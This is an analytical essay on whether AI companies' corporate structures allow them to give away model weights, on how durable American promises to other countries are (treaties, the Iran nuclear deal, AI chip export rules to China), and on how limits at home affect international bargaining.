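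Public shareholders have almost no say, because ordinary shares can never have more than 49.9% of the vote, however many the company sells. But if most of the founders cannot agree, their special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, and the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

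The trust is not completely secure either. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end it, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that under the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

### Releasing an older model

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model two generations behind its best. The old model earns little, and the company hopes outside developers will improve it and get used to the company's tools.

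Directors at any of the four companies could decide this alone, and in practice might leave it to the chief executive. A shareholder could sue on the company's behalf, but would usually have to ask the board to bring the case first, or show that asking would be pointless. Even then, the suit would almost certainly fail, because the directors had a rational business purpose.

Meta was free to give away its AI models and equally free to stop. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, then its best model. Mark Zuckerberg gave business reasons for doing so: Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, outside developers would improve the technology, and Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's system. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published in future.

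Alphabet's DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. OpenAI published two models in August 2025 but withheld stronger ones. No Delaware court seems to have held that such a release breached a director's duty.

These releases are good evidence that ordinary corporations can give away valuable technology, but weaker evidence that they can do so with no commercial return, because each company could expect something back, such as customers, researchers or a better reputation.

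### Giving frontier weights to an international body

Suppose an international laboratory asks a company for the weights of its best model, which earns most of the company's revenue. The laboratory wants to study how the model might escape control, and it offers no payment.

The terms of the gift would matter as much as the company's legal form. The company would keep its own copy of the weights and could go on selling access. It might lose very little if the laboratory had to guard the weights closely and use them only for research, but it might lose most of its business if the laboratory could publish them or offer a free service. The company might also need a government licence for the transfer.

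The directors of an ordinary corporation, such as Alphabet or Meta, could approve a transfer without a shareholder vote, but they would need a reason connected to the company's own value. They could say that the laboratory might find dangerous flaws, that cooperation might prevent harsher regulation, or that a disaster caused by AI would ruin the company along with everyone else. A court would probably accept such reasons for a restricted transfer.

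Directors could not justify a gift by pointing to their shareholders' other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so directors should consider the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy. The judge held that directors owe duties to investors only as shareholders of the company they direct. Directors who admitted that a gift would hurt the company but help the world would be making the same mistake as Henry Ford.

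**A PBC.** The directors of Anthropic or OpenAI could openly say that the gift was for humanity's benefit. They should also examine what it would cost shareholders and whom a theft of the weights might harm, because the *Drakes Landing* judge suggested that directors have to inform themselves about all three interests. If they did so properly and had no conflicts, they would probably win a lawsuit over a restricted transfer. The outcome of a suit over an unrestricted transfer is harder to predict, since a court might doubt that the directors had taken shareholders' financial interests into account.

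At Anthropic, anyone with $2 million of shares could bring the challenge. Amazon and Google would qualify if they still held enough of their non-voting shares, because the statute's threshold is based on shares rather than votes. Both compete with Anthropic in some markets, so a judge might question their motives. The trust could replace the directors it elects, perhaps before the transfer happened. At OpenAI, the nonprofit could replace the PBC's board, and the attorneys general could intervene if they thought the nonprofit had neglected its mission.

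### Transferring nearly everything

A company might hand nearly all of its models, data centres, contracts and research teams to an international project. The directors of a Delaware company could not do this alone, because state law requires the holders of a majority of the voting shares to approve a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets.

That vote may be easier to win than the lawsuit that would follow. The founders control about half the votes or more at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic. The vote would probably be enough if the project paid a fair price. An ordinary board selling the business for cash would have to seek the best price it reasonably could. A PBC's board could accept less from a buyer that would serve its mission better. The law professor Stavros Gadinis had that situation in mind when he discussed the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk. According to ABC News'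 *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), he thought Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, whatever they thought of Musk as an owner.

If the project paid nothing, an ordinary corporation would be committing waste, and a listed company could never get every shareholder to agree to it. A PBC probably couldn't make the transfer either. Its directors have wide freedom to balance the three interests, but a transfer that gave shareholders nothing in return would be hard to describe as balancing. Creditors could also ask a court to undo the gift if the company could no longer pay its debts.

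OpenAI's promise to assist another project could fall anywhere between these cases. The board could probably lend researchers, share safety methods or cancel a competing product without a shareholder vote. If "assisting" meant merging into the other project, OpenAI would need consent from its shareholders and, in practice, from the two attorneys general.

### Contracts, investors and staff

A board that is legally free to share may still be unable to afford to. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of artificial general intelligence. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion in hand. A company with commitments this large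 needs to earn money from its best models. Its suppliers could enforce their contracts, and the business judgment rule would be no defence.

Voting control protects directors from some of the pressure of a falling share price. A hostile bidder might replace the directors of a company without a controlling shareholder, but nobody can take over Anthropic by buying its listed shares. Investors can still pay less for new shares, though. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would discount the stock because of the company's public purpose. A lower price makes it more expensive to raise money and hurts employees who are paid partly in shares.

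Employees may be the strongest check on what directors can give away. OpenAI's nonprofit board owed its duty to the organization's mission rather than to investors, so it was legally freer than almost any other board in the industry. When it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A board that tried to give away the company's main asset could expect a similar revolt.

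Staff can also push for restraint. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter in 2026 asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the letter led directly to training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced that the company had put off training its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the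 delay. The chief executive also said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural break between models and would use the computers for other work. Outsiders cannot easily tell, so the cost to shareholders is uncertain.

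Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Mowshowitz had read the company's October filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own. The announcement suggests that a newly listed company has more room for costly caution than investors might expect from its prospectus.

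But Anthropic's delay is only weak evidence that its directors could give a frontier model away, because the company gave up time without giving up any technology. Better security protects the company's most valuable asset, and customers will pay for a model they can trust. The directors of an ordinary corporation could have ordered the same delay for those reasons alone.

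## Whether an offer will last: reversal by later governments

Even if a leader gets an offer past Congress, the regulators and its own shareholders, the recipient may refuse it for fear that it won't last. Credibility here means the recipient's belief that a promise will outlast the government that made it. Roosevelt's atomic promises to Churchill lasted barely a year after his death. A country that gives something up for American technology has to guess whether the next president will keep the promise, and sometimes whether the current one will still keep it next year.

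### Four forms of promise

An American president can make a promise to another country in four main forms.

| Form | Who must approve it | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | In practice the president, usually after a notice period | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972–2002 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of both houses | Perhaps the president, but only Congress can repeal the law that carries it out | The trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, since 2020 |
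| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Any president | The Paris Agreement on climate change |
| Political commitment | The president | Any president, at once | The Iran nuclear deal |

International law treats the first three as binding and calls them all treaties, while a political commitment has no legal force. American law uses the word "treaty" only for agreements the Senate has approved, as the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains.

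The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. According to *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan, 2018), Congress and presidents have long argued over the procedure, and presidents have mostly got their way. In 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had the power. George W. Bush gave notice in 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2. Thirty-two members of the House sued him, and a federal judge dismissed that case too.

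Congress has tried to stop presidents from withdrawing from one treaty on their own. A December 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on whether the law is valid.

Congress can also break a treaty by itself. In 1888 it barred Chinese labourers from returning to the United States, although the United States had promised China by treaty that those already living in the country could come and go. The Supreme Court upheld the law the next year because a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts.

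An agreement approved by both houses of Congress is probably harder to undo than a treaty, even though it needs fewer votes in the Senate. According to Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, the Constitution gives the executive the main responsibility for entering into agreements, but Congress has an essential role. If Congress has written the promise into a statute, a president who withdraws from the agreement must still obey the statute until Congress repeals it.

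The Paris Agreement shows how little an executive agreement binds later presidents. The United States joined under Barack Obama in 2016, left under Donald Trump in 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026.

International law is stricter than American practice about leaving treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may leave an agreement as its text allows, or if all the parties consent. If the text has no exit clause, the country generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A fundamental change of circumstances justifies leaving only in narrow cases. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that one such case might arise if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

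Most arms control treaties have exit clauses. The ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both let a member leave if it declares that extraordinary events have forced it to. Finke would put a similar clause into an AI agreement, because governments' views of AI will change quickly and few would sign an agreement they could never leave. Such a clause would make governments more willing to sign but their commitments less reliable.

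### What durability is worth

Suppose a leader offers access to a technology that is worth 10 a year to the recipient while the offer lasts. To accept, the recipient must pay 60 once, perhaps by closing a programme of its own. The first year is certain, and after that the offer has the same chance, *s*, of surviving each year. On average the recipient gets

10 + 10*s* + 10*s*² + 10*s*³ + … = 10 / (1 − *s*)

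If the offer has a 95% chance of surviving each year, it is worth 200, far more than what the recipient gives up for it. At 75% it is worth 40, and the recipient should refuse. The recipient breaks even at about 83%, when the offer lasts six years on average. An offer can therefore be a bad bargain even if most people would call it fairly safe in any given year.

This assumes that

- the chance of survival is the same every year
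- an offer that ends never comes back
- the recipient values later years as much as the first
- the recipient can't recover any of the 60
- the recipient cares only about the average result.

The result depends heavily on some of these assumptions. If the recipient values each year's benefit 5% less than the previous year's, the break-even rises to about 88%. If the technology will matter for only five years, the offer is worth at most 50, and even a perfectly reliable leader could not persuade the recipient to accept. The five-year case might apply to AI if the shorter forecasts are right.

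The risk of reversal also jumps when a new president takes office. Suppose an offer is worth 10 a year to the recipient, is safe during each four-year term, and has an even chance of surviving into the next. A recipient who accepts on the first day of a term can expect a total of 80. With one year of the term left, the expected total is 50. A president who wants a large concession in exchange for access should therefore make the offer early in a term.

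A notice period helps only a little. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to build one. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites had shorter notice periods. In the example, four months' notice adds about 3.3 to the value of the offer, so the offer with 75% survival is still well short of 60.

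### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. In November the State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. Obama could hardly have chosen a stronger form. In September, 58 senators had voted to advance a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 needed. That left at most 42 supporters, and a treaty would have required 67 votes if every senator voted.

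In March 2015, before the nuclear deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

Under the nuclear deal, Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The sanctions relief began in January 2016, and Iran's oil exports roughly doubled. International inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits, but on 8 May 2018, less than two and a half years after the relief began, Trump announced that the United States was leaving.

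The deal was also worth less while it lasted because investors could see the risk that it would be reversed. Large European banks mostly avoided doing business with Iran. Iran Air ordered about 100 aircraft from Airbus and received three before the United States revoked the export licences. In the numerical example the benefit is fixed at 10 a year, but doubts about the future can reduce it from the start, because companies are reluctant to invest in factories or aircraft when the permission they depend on may end in two years.

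Iran had partly protected itself by putting most of the centrifuges into storage instead of destroying them, so it could recover some of what it had given up. It stayed within the limits for about a year after Trump left the deal, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% that the deal allowed. A recipient that can take back its own concession can accept a less reliable promise, but the leader then can't rely on that concession as much.

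When Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, which no American negotiator could give. In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister suggested that Congress could at least make a political statement supporting the deal, but that would not have been binding either. The two governments had other disputes, so the missing guarantee was not the only reason the talks failed.

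It is less clear that a treaty would have saved the deal. Trump could have left a treaty, as Bush did in 2001. But a deal with 67 votes would have had many Republican supporters, so leaving it would have hurt him more politically.

### Eight changes of chip policy in 22 months

American rules on AI chips are domestic rules, not promises to China in any of the four forms, so the government can change them without breaking an agreement. However, Trump allowed H200 sales after meeting Xi, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the result as a licensing agreement that the two governments negotiated. That arrangement was therefore close to a political commitment.

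| Date | American decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's government issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter, worldwide |
| April 2025 | Trump's government bans sales of the H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Trump's government allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| September 2025 | BIS extends its blacklists to companies that listed firms own (the Affiliates Rule) | Tighter |
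| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that China may buy the much faster H200, and BIS follows with a rule in January | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips abroad | Tighter |

Changes of government explain only some of these reversals. Biden's officials published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before they left office, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration abandoned it that May. The H200 permission also relaxed controls from 2022, when Biden was president. But Trump reversed his own decisions on the H20 and the Affiliates Rule. A recipient who considers only changes of government will therefore underestimate the risk of reversal, because one person can change the policy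 between elections.

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". Even when BIS withdrew the worldwide rule in May 2025, it also warned companies on the same day that using certain Huawei chips could violate American law, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Careful readers could also have anticipated the November 2026 rule. Ten months earlier, in January, Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) said that the H200 rule's conditions on remote use might foreshadow a change in the old policy on renting.

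Courts could undo the H200 arrangement as well. The government takes 25% of the chips' value through a tariff it collects when they pass through the United States for testing. Congress has forbidden BIS to charge a fee in connection with an export licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds the arrangement's legality debatable on both grounds. According to the report, it is also doubtful that anyone is in a position to sue. Nvidia could, but if it won, the government might stop granting licences.

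One of the eight changes was an explicit exchange. China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Neither legislature had to approve the exchange, and each government had a reason to keep its word as long as the other could retaliate.

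Fear of retaliation may have affected enforcement too. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Few countries have this kind of leverage, but a recipient that does has less need of a promise that binds later presidents.

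### How China responded

Beijing's sharpest early response came after the United States reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chips. A few weeks later, on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Officials then sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

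Pride may have played a part. Lutnick had said on television that China was not getting "our best stuff, not our second best stuff, not even our third best". Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, citing the *Financial Times*, says that Chinese officials found the remark insulting and promoted Chinese-made chips more strongly.

The Chinese government was just as hesitant about the H200. In December 2025 it held emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders, according to Khawam. In late February 2026 an American official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The first deliveries arrived in August under Beijing's import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026)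 reports that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s, and Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why.

Chinese companies wanted to buy the chips, and Khawam reports demand for millions, but their government held the companies back. American unreliability seems a poor explanation for this. Fear of another reversal should have made China buy quickly, because a chip keeps working after US policy changes.

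In the case of the H20, according to Khawam, Beijing probably wanted to protect its own chipmakers from competition and to press for something better. Credibility matters here, but less directly. If Chinese companies filled their data centres with Nvidia chips and wrote their software for them, Chinese chipmakers would lose years of customers, a loss equivalent to the 60 in the example. Accepting that loss makes sense only if American supply will continue for a long time. The rules on the H20 and H200 changed three times within nine months, so Beijing had little reason to expect that, although it might have made the same choice with a steadier supplier.

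China openly complained of bad faith after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion that went against the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). BIS presented the rule as a way to stop people evading existing restrictions, so by its account nothing had changed. Truman and Attlee had a similar quarrel over "full and effective cooperation", but they had a signed text to refer to.

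Despite the complaints, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over chips unresolved.

### Are democracies' promises more durable?

Many political scientists think democracies make more reliable promises than other states. A democratic leader needs the agreement of several institutions to commit the country, so only promises with broad support get through, and they should be hard to undo for the same reason. Foreigners can also follow the debate and judge how solid the support is, which is much harder in China.

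The best evidence comes from military alliances. In 2003 the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies were less likely than non-democracies to break their alliance obligations in wars between 1816 and 1944. In 2009 Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that non-democracies became more likely to violate their alliances when a new leader came to power with different supporters from the previous leader's, but democracies did not.

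Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in 2004, finding that democracies were less likely to come to the aid of an ally at war. They argued that regular changes of government make democracies' policies less steady. But Leeds checked each state's conduct against the exact terms of its treaty, while Gartzke and Gleditsch looked at whether it joined the fighting. A democracy that promises little and does exactly what it promised would do well on the first test and badly on the second. This suggests that a country hoping to receive technology would benefit from getting exact terms.

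The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared American agreements from 1982 to 2012 and found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. This fits the theory, but the legal form may not be the cause. Presidents tend to send the Senate the agreements that both parties already support, and those would probably last in any form.

The 1958 atomic agreement with Britain suggests that shared interests can matter more than legal form in making an agreement last. Congress never voted to approve it, yet it has lasted 68 years under thirteen presidents. It does, however, let either country refuse to share any particular secret.

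The theory also assumes that a promise is about as hard to undo as it was to make. This is false in practice for American treaties, because a president can withdraw alone from a treaty that took 67 Senate votes to approve. The assumption holds much better for statutes, but when Congress has legislated on sharing technology, it has mostly forbidden it. Its ban on atomic exchange stood for five years before the first small exception, and the Wolf Amendment has restricted NASA since 2011. American refusals to share have therefore tended to last longer than American offers. A president who wants an offer to last as long would need Congress to write it into law.

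### What a later government can take back

A later government can stop sending technology, but it can't take back what a recipient has already learned. How much the credibility of an offer matters therefore depends on what the leader shares.

| What the leader gives | What a later government can do |
|---|---|
| Information, such as a weapon design or model weights | Refuse further information |
| Equipment, such as chips | Refuse new chips, spare parts and support |
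| Access, such as use of a model or rented computing power | Cut it off |

A recipient of information has to trust the leader only until delivery. No president could take back American warhead designs once Britain had them. But a recipient that relies on continued access has to trust every later government for as long as it needs the technology. In June 2026, foreign users of two Anthropic models lost access for a couple of weeks. That November, companies renting chips to Chinese customers in Malaysia got 90 days to obtain a licence.

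Chips fall between the two. American conditions on their use are difficult to audit or enforce once the chips are in China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. A remote off switch would make chips much more like access, so the Chinese regulator's question to Nvidia was sensible, whatever other motives the regulator had.

As a result, a recipient that doubts the leader will ask for information early, while a leader that doubts the recipient will offer access, which it can withdraw if the recipient cheats. Access is also easier to defend at home, since a president can tell Congress that it can be revoked. But that assurance gives the recipient a reason not to give up much in return.

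Model weights protect a recipient against a later reversal less fully than a bomb design does. Britain could use a 1958 design for many years, but a model that leads the field today may be well behind within a year. A country that received its weights would keep that model permanently but would still depend on the US government and the company for the next one.

Some bargains avoid the problem by letting each side reverse its concession if the other does. For example, the leader can give access while the recipient pauses a programme without dismantling it. The swap of rare earths for the Affiliates Rule worked this way. Such bargains are much harder to arrange when the leader wants something permanent, such as the destruction of a factory, because the recipient would need something permanent in return or a promise it could trust for decades.

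## Whether limits at home strengthen a negotiator

Limits at home make a leader's offers smaller and less reliable, but they can also help it bargain. If a president can show that Congress would reject a generous deal, a foreign government may settle for a less generous one. Some evidence, mostly from European treaties and trade talks, suggests that this works. The tactic depends on conditions that American negotiators rarely met in 1945 and 1946, and may not meet with China now.

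### Schelling's claim

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in a 1956 essay that limits at home can strengthen a negotiator. Schelling (1980) wrote in a later edition that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a negotiator who cannot concede leaves the other side to choose between the offer and no deal.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer can refuse to pay more, but the seller may guess that this is a bluff. If the buyer instead makes a binding bet with a third person, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000 in all. That is more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

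A statute can serve the same purpose as the bet. If the president can decide alone, foreign negotiators may hold out, expecting the United States to give way rather than end the talks. They have less reason to hold out if a law fixes the American position and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it.

Schelling also described how the tactic can fail. The other side may not know about the limit or may not believe in it. The seller might pay the third person to cancel the bet, much as a foreign government might lobby Congress. And both sides may bind themselves to positions that don't overlap.

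### Putnam's two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam built a more general theory on this idea. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a national leader as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and one with legislators, interest groups and voters at home. The people at the second table have to ratify whatever the leader agrees to at the first. Putnam uses "ratification" for any approval at home that a deal needs to take effect, including informal approval. If an agreement depended on the chip industry and the industry refused to cooperate, ratification would fail even without a vote.

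A leader's "win-set" is all the deals that would be approved by the people whose consent the leader needs at home. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so a smaller win-set makes a deal less likely. But it also makes the leader harder to pressure into concessions. During the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The Senate approved the two canal treaties in 1978 with 68 votes each, one more than required.

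The size of a win-set depends partly on how much people at home would lose without a deal. Putnam expects fairly self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. An entrenched dictatorship bargains from a weaker position, because its diplomats cannot easily claim that opinion at home rules out a concession.

Putnam also distinguishes two ways a government can break a promise. It may choose to cheat, or it may fail to deliver because it can't get the agreement ratified at home, which Putnam calls "involuntary defection". The risk of involuntary defection can deter even a partner who fully trusts the negotiator. Outsiders also find it hard to tell the two apart, so a president who has changed his mind can blame Congress.

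### A bargain on a scale from 0 to 100

Suppose a technological leader and a rival are negotiating over how much access the rival gets to a technology, from 0 (none) to 100 (full). The rival needs at least 30 to make a deal worthwhile, and the leader's president would grant up to 70. They could agree on anything between 30 and 70. If they split the difference, they settle at 50.

Now suppose the deal needs the Senate's consent, and the pivotal senator, whose vote decides the matter, has a lower limit than the president.

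| Most the pivotal senator accepts | Possible deals | Result if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30–70 | 50 |
| 40 | 30–40 | 35 |
| 25 | None | No deal |

With a limit of 40, the president gives up 15 fewer points. The rival still gains from a deal, but only 5 points instead of 20. With a limit of 25, neither gains the 20 points that each would have gained at 50.

On these numbers, the ideal senator for the president would have a limit barely above 30. But presidents seldom know a rival's minimum that precisely. Suppose the minimum might be 45 instead of 30, and the president cannot tell which. Without the senator, the two sides would settle at 57.5 or 50. With a limit of 40, they would settle at 35 or not at all. If *p* is the chance that the minimum is 45, and the president's gain is the distance below 70, the limit helps the president only when

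35(1 − *p*) > 20(1 − *p*) + 12.5*p*

This is true when *p* is less than about 55%. At even odds, the president's average gain rises slightly, from 16.25 to 17.5, but half the deals disappear and the rival's average gain falls from 16.25 to 2.5. A small advantage for one side can therefore eliminate much of their potential combined gain.

The example also assumes the president wants to give as little access as possible. A president who wanted a joint project because the technology was dangerous might see a result of 35 as a loss.

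### What the later models add

Theorists have since examined what happens when the two sides know less, or when both face limits. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, modelled negotiators who both have to satisfy someone at home. If one faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the more constrained negotiator does better than if neither were constrained. In the example, if the senator's limit is 40 and the rival's ratifiers insist on at least 38, the midpoint rises from 35 to 39 and the rival recovers some of its loss. If they insist on 45, there is no deal, even though both negotiators would have settled at 50.

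Tarar found that incomplete information can reverse the advantage. It can also cause a delay that leaves both sides worse off than if neither had faced any limit. This is plausible, because every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate the limits they face at home. A foreign government that hears "the Senate will never accept this" has to decide whether to believe it, and may wait to find out.

A negotiator therefore has to convince the other side that the proposed deal will pass at home but that a slightly more generous one would not. Putnam describes how Jimmy Carter managed this before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany wanted the United States to cut its oil imports by lifting price controls. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and then discussed his political problems at length with Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor. Schmidt came to accept that Carter could not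 end the controls at once but could do so by 1981.

It also matters whether the negotiator can change the ratifiers' minds. Carter offered wavering senators public works projects and other favours to win their votes for the canal treaties. The favours made ratification more likely, but they weaken the argument that the Senate's limit is fixed. In the example, a president who could use such favours to win the pivotal senator's vote for a deal at 50 cannot honestly insist on 40, and a well-informed rival would tell him to offer them.

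Theorists disagree about whether ratifiers with milder limits help their negotiator. If the senator would accept anything up to 60, splitting the difference between 30 and 60 gives 45 instead of 50, so the limit helps the president. In many models, however, the senator has no effect, because the two sides would have agreed on 50 anyway and the senator prefers 50 to no deal. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, objects that such models treat every vote as a final choice between the deal and nothing. Real legislators can reject a deal and expect the negotiators to come back with a better one. Humphreys finds that ratifiers who can do this usually help their negotiator, even if they would prefer any deal to none.

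Humphreys's result applies to ratifiers who would be worse off without an agreement. It applies less well to senators who are content to share nothing, as many were with the atomic secret and many are with advanced chips.

### Tests in Europe

The most systematic test in this literature uses the Treaty of Amsterdam, which the European Union's 15 governments agreed in 1997. They began with an ambitious draft covering 79 issues and left existing rules unchanged on 39 of them. For *In View of Ratification*, Hug and König (2002) recorded each government's position on every issue. They used a public opinion survey to estimate the positions of the parties in each parliament and identified the party whose votes would decide ratification. A government gained up to one point for each issue on which the final treaty was closer to its position than the draft had been.

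| Who preferred existing rules to the draft in a policy area | Government's average gain for each such area |
|---|---|
| Government and pivotal party in parliament | 11.6 points |
| Only the pivotal party | 5.7 points |
| Only the government | 5.9 points |

This supports Schelling, since a reluctant government did better if its parliament was reluctant too. But the figure of 11.6 is based on only 15 governments, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 22. Hug and König also had to weight every issue equally, because they did not know which ones each government cared about most.

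The gains came from removing things from a draft, so the study is better evidence that a reluctant parliament helps a government refuse than that it helps the government get something in return. The finding still matters to a leader trying to resist a rival's demands for technology.

König and Slapin (2004) examined the same treaty and found that governments did best with a hawkish parliament and moderate divisions at home. Governments with deep divisions did badly, possibly because other countries can't tell what they would accept, so they look unreliable rather than firm.

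Trade talks provide a different type of evidence. The European Common Market did better than the United States in the Kennedy Round of 1963–1967, even though it had only six members and depended on American military protection. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) attributes Europe's frequent successes to institutions that restrict what its negotiators can concede, and examines the farm talks of 1986–1993 in detail. European and American negotiators agreed on farm subsidies in November 1992, but France objected, and a year later the Americans accepted softer terms. This fits the theory well, but Europe's large market might have brought it the same concession, and a single negotiation is not enough to separate the two explanations.

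Hug and König note, however, that a 1993 book of case studies, which Putnam co-edited, found hardly any general support for the simple version of the claim. European governments are also an easy test of the claim, because they negotiate with one another constantly and know one another's parliaments well. The United States and the Soviet Union lacked this familiarity in 1945.

Leaders may not want the bargaining advantage that limits at home can provide, even when it is available. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states avoid tying their hands because they value the freedom to change course. Reiter is writing about threats of war, where a binding promise could be disastrous, so the argument applies less strongly to technology deals.

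### Did the Senate help American negotiators in 1945 and 1946?

In December 1945 Byrnes seemed well placed to use the Senate as leverage in Moscow. Senators had just objected to his plan for a scientific exchange, and he would need two thirds of them to approve any treaty. Stalin could not plausibly claim to face a similar limit. Byrnes could have told Molotov that the Senate would allow no exchange without inspection, and asked for a Soviet concession on that basis.

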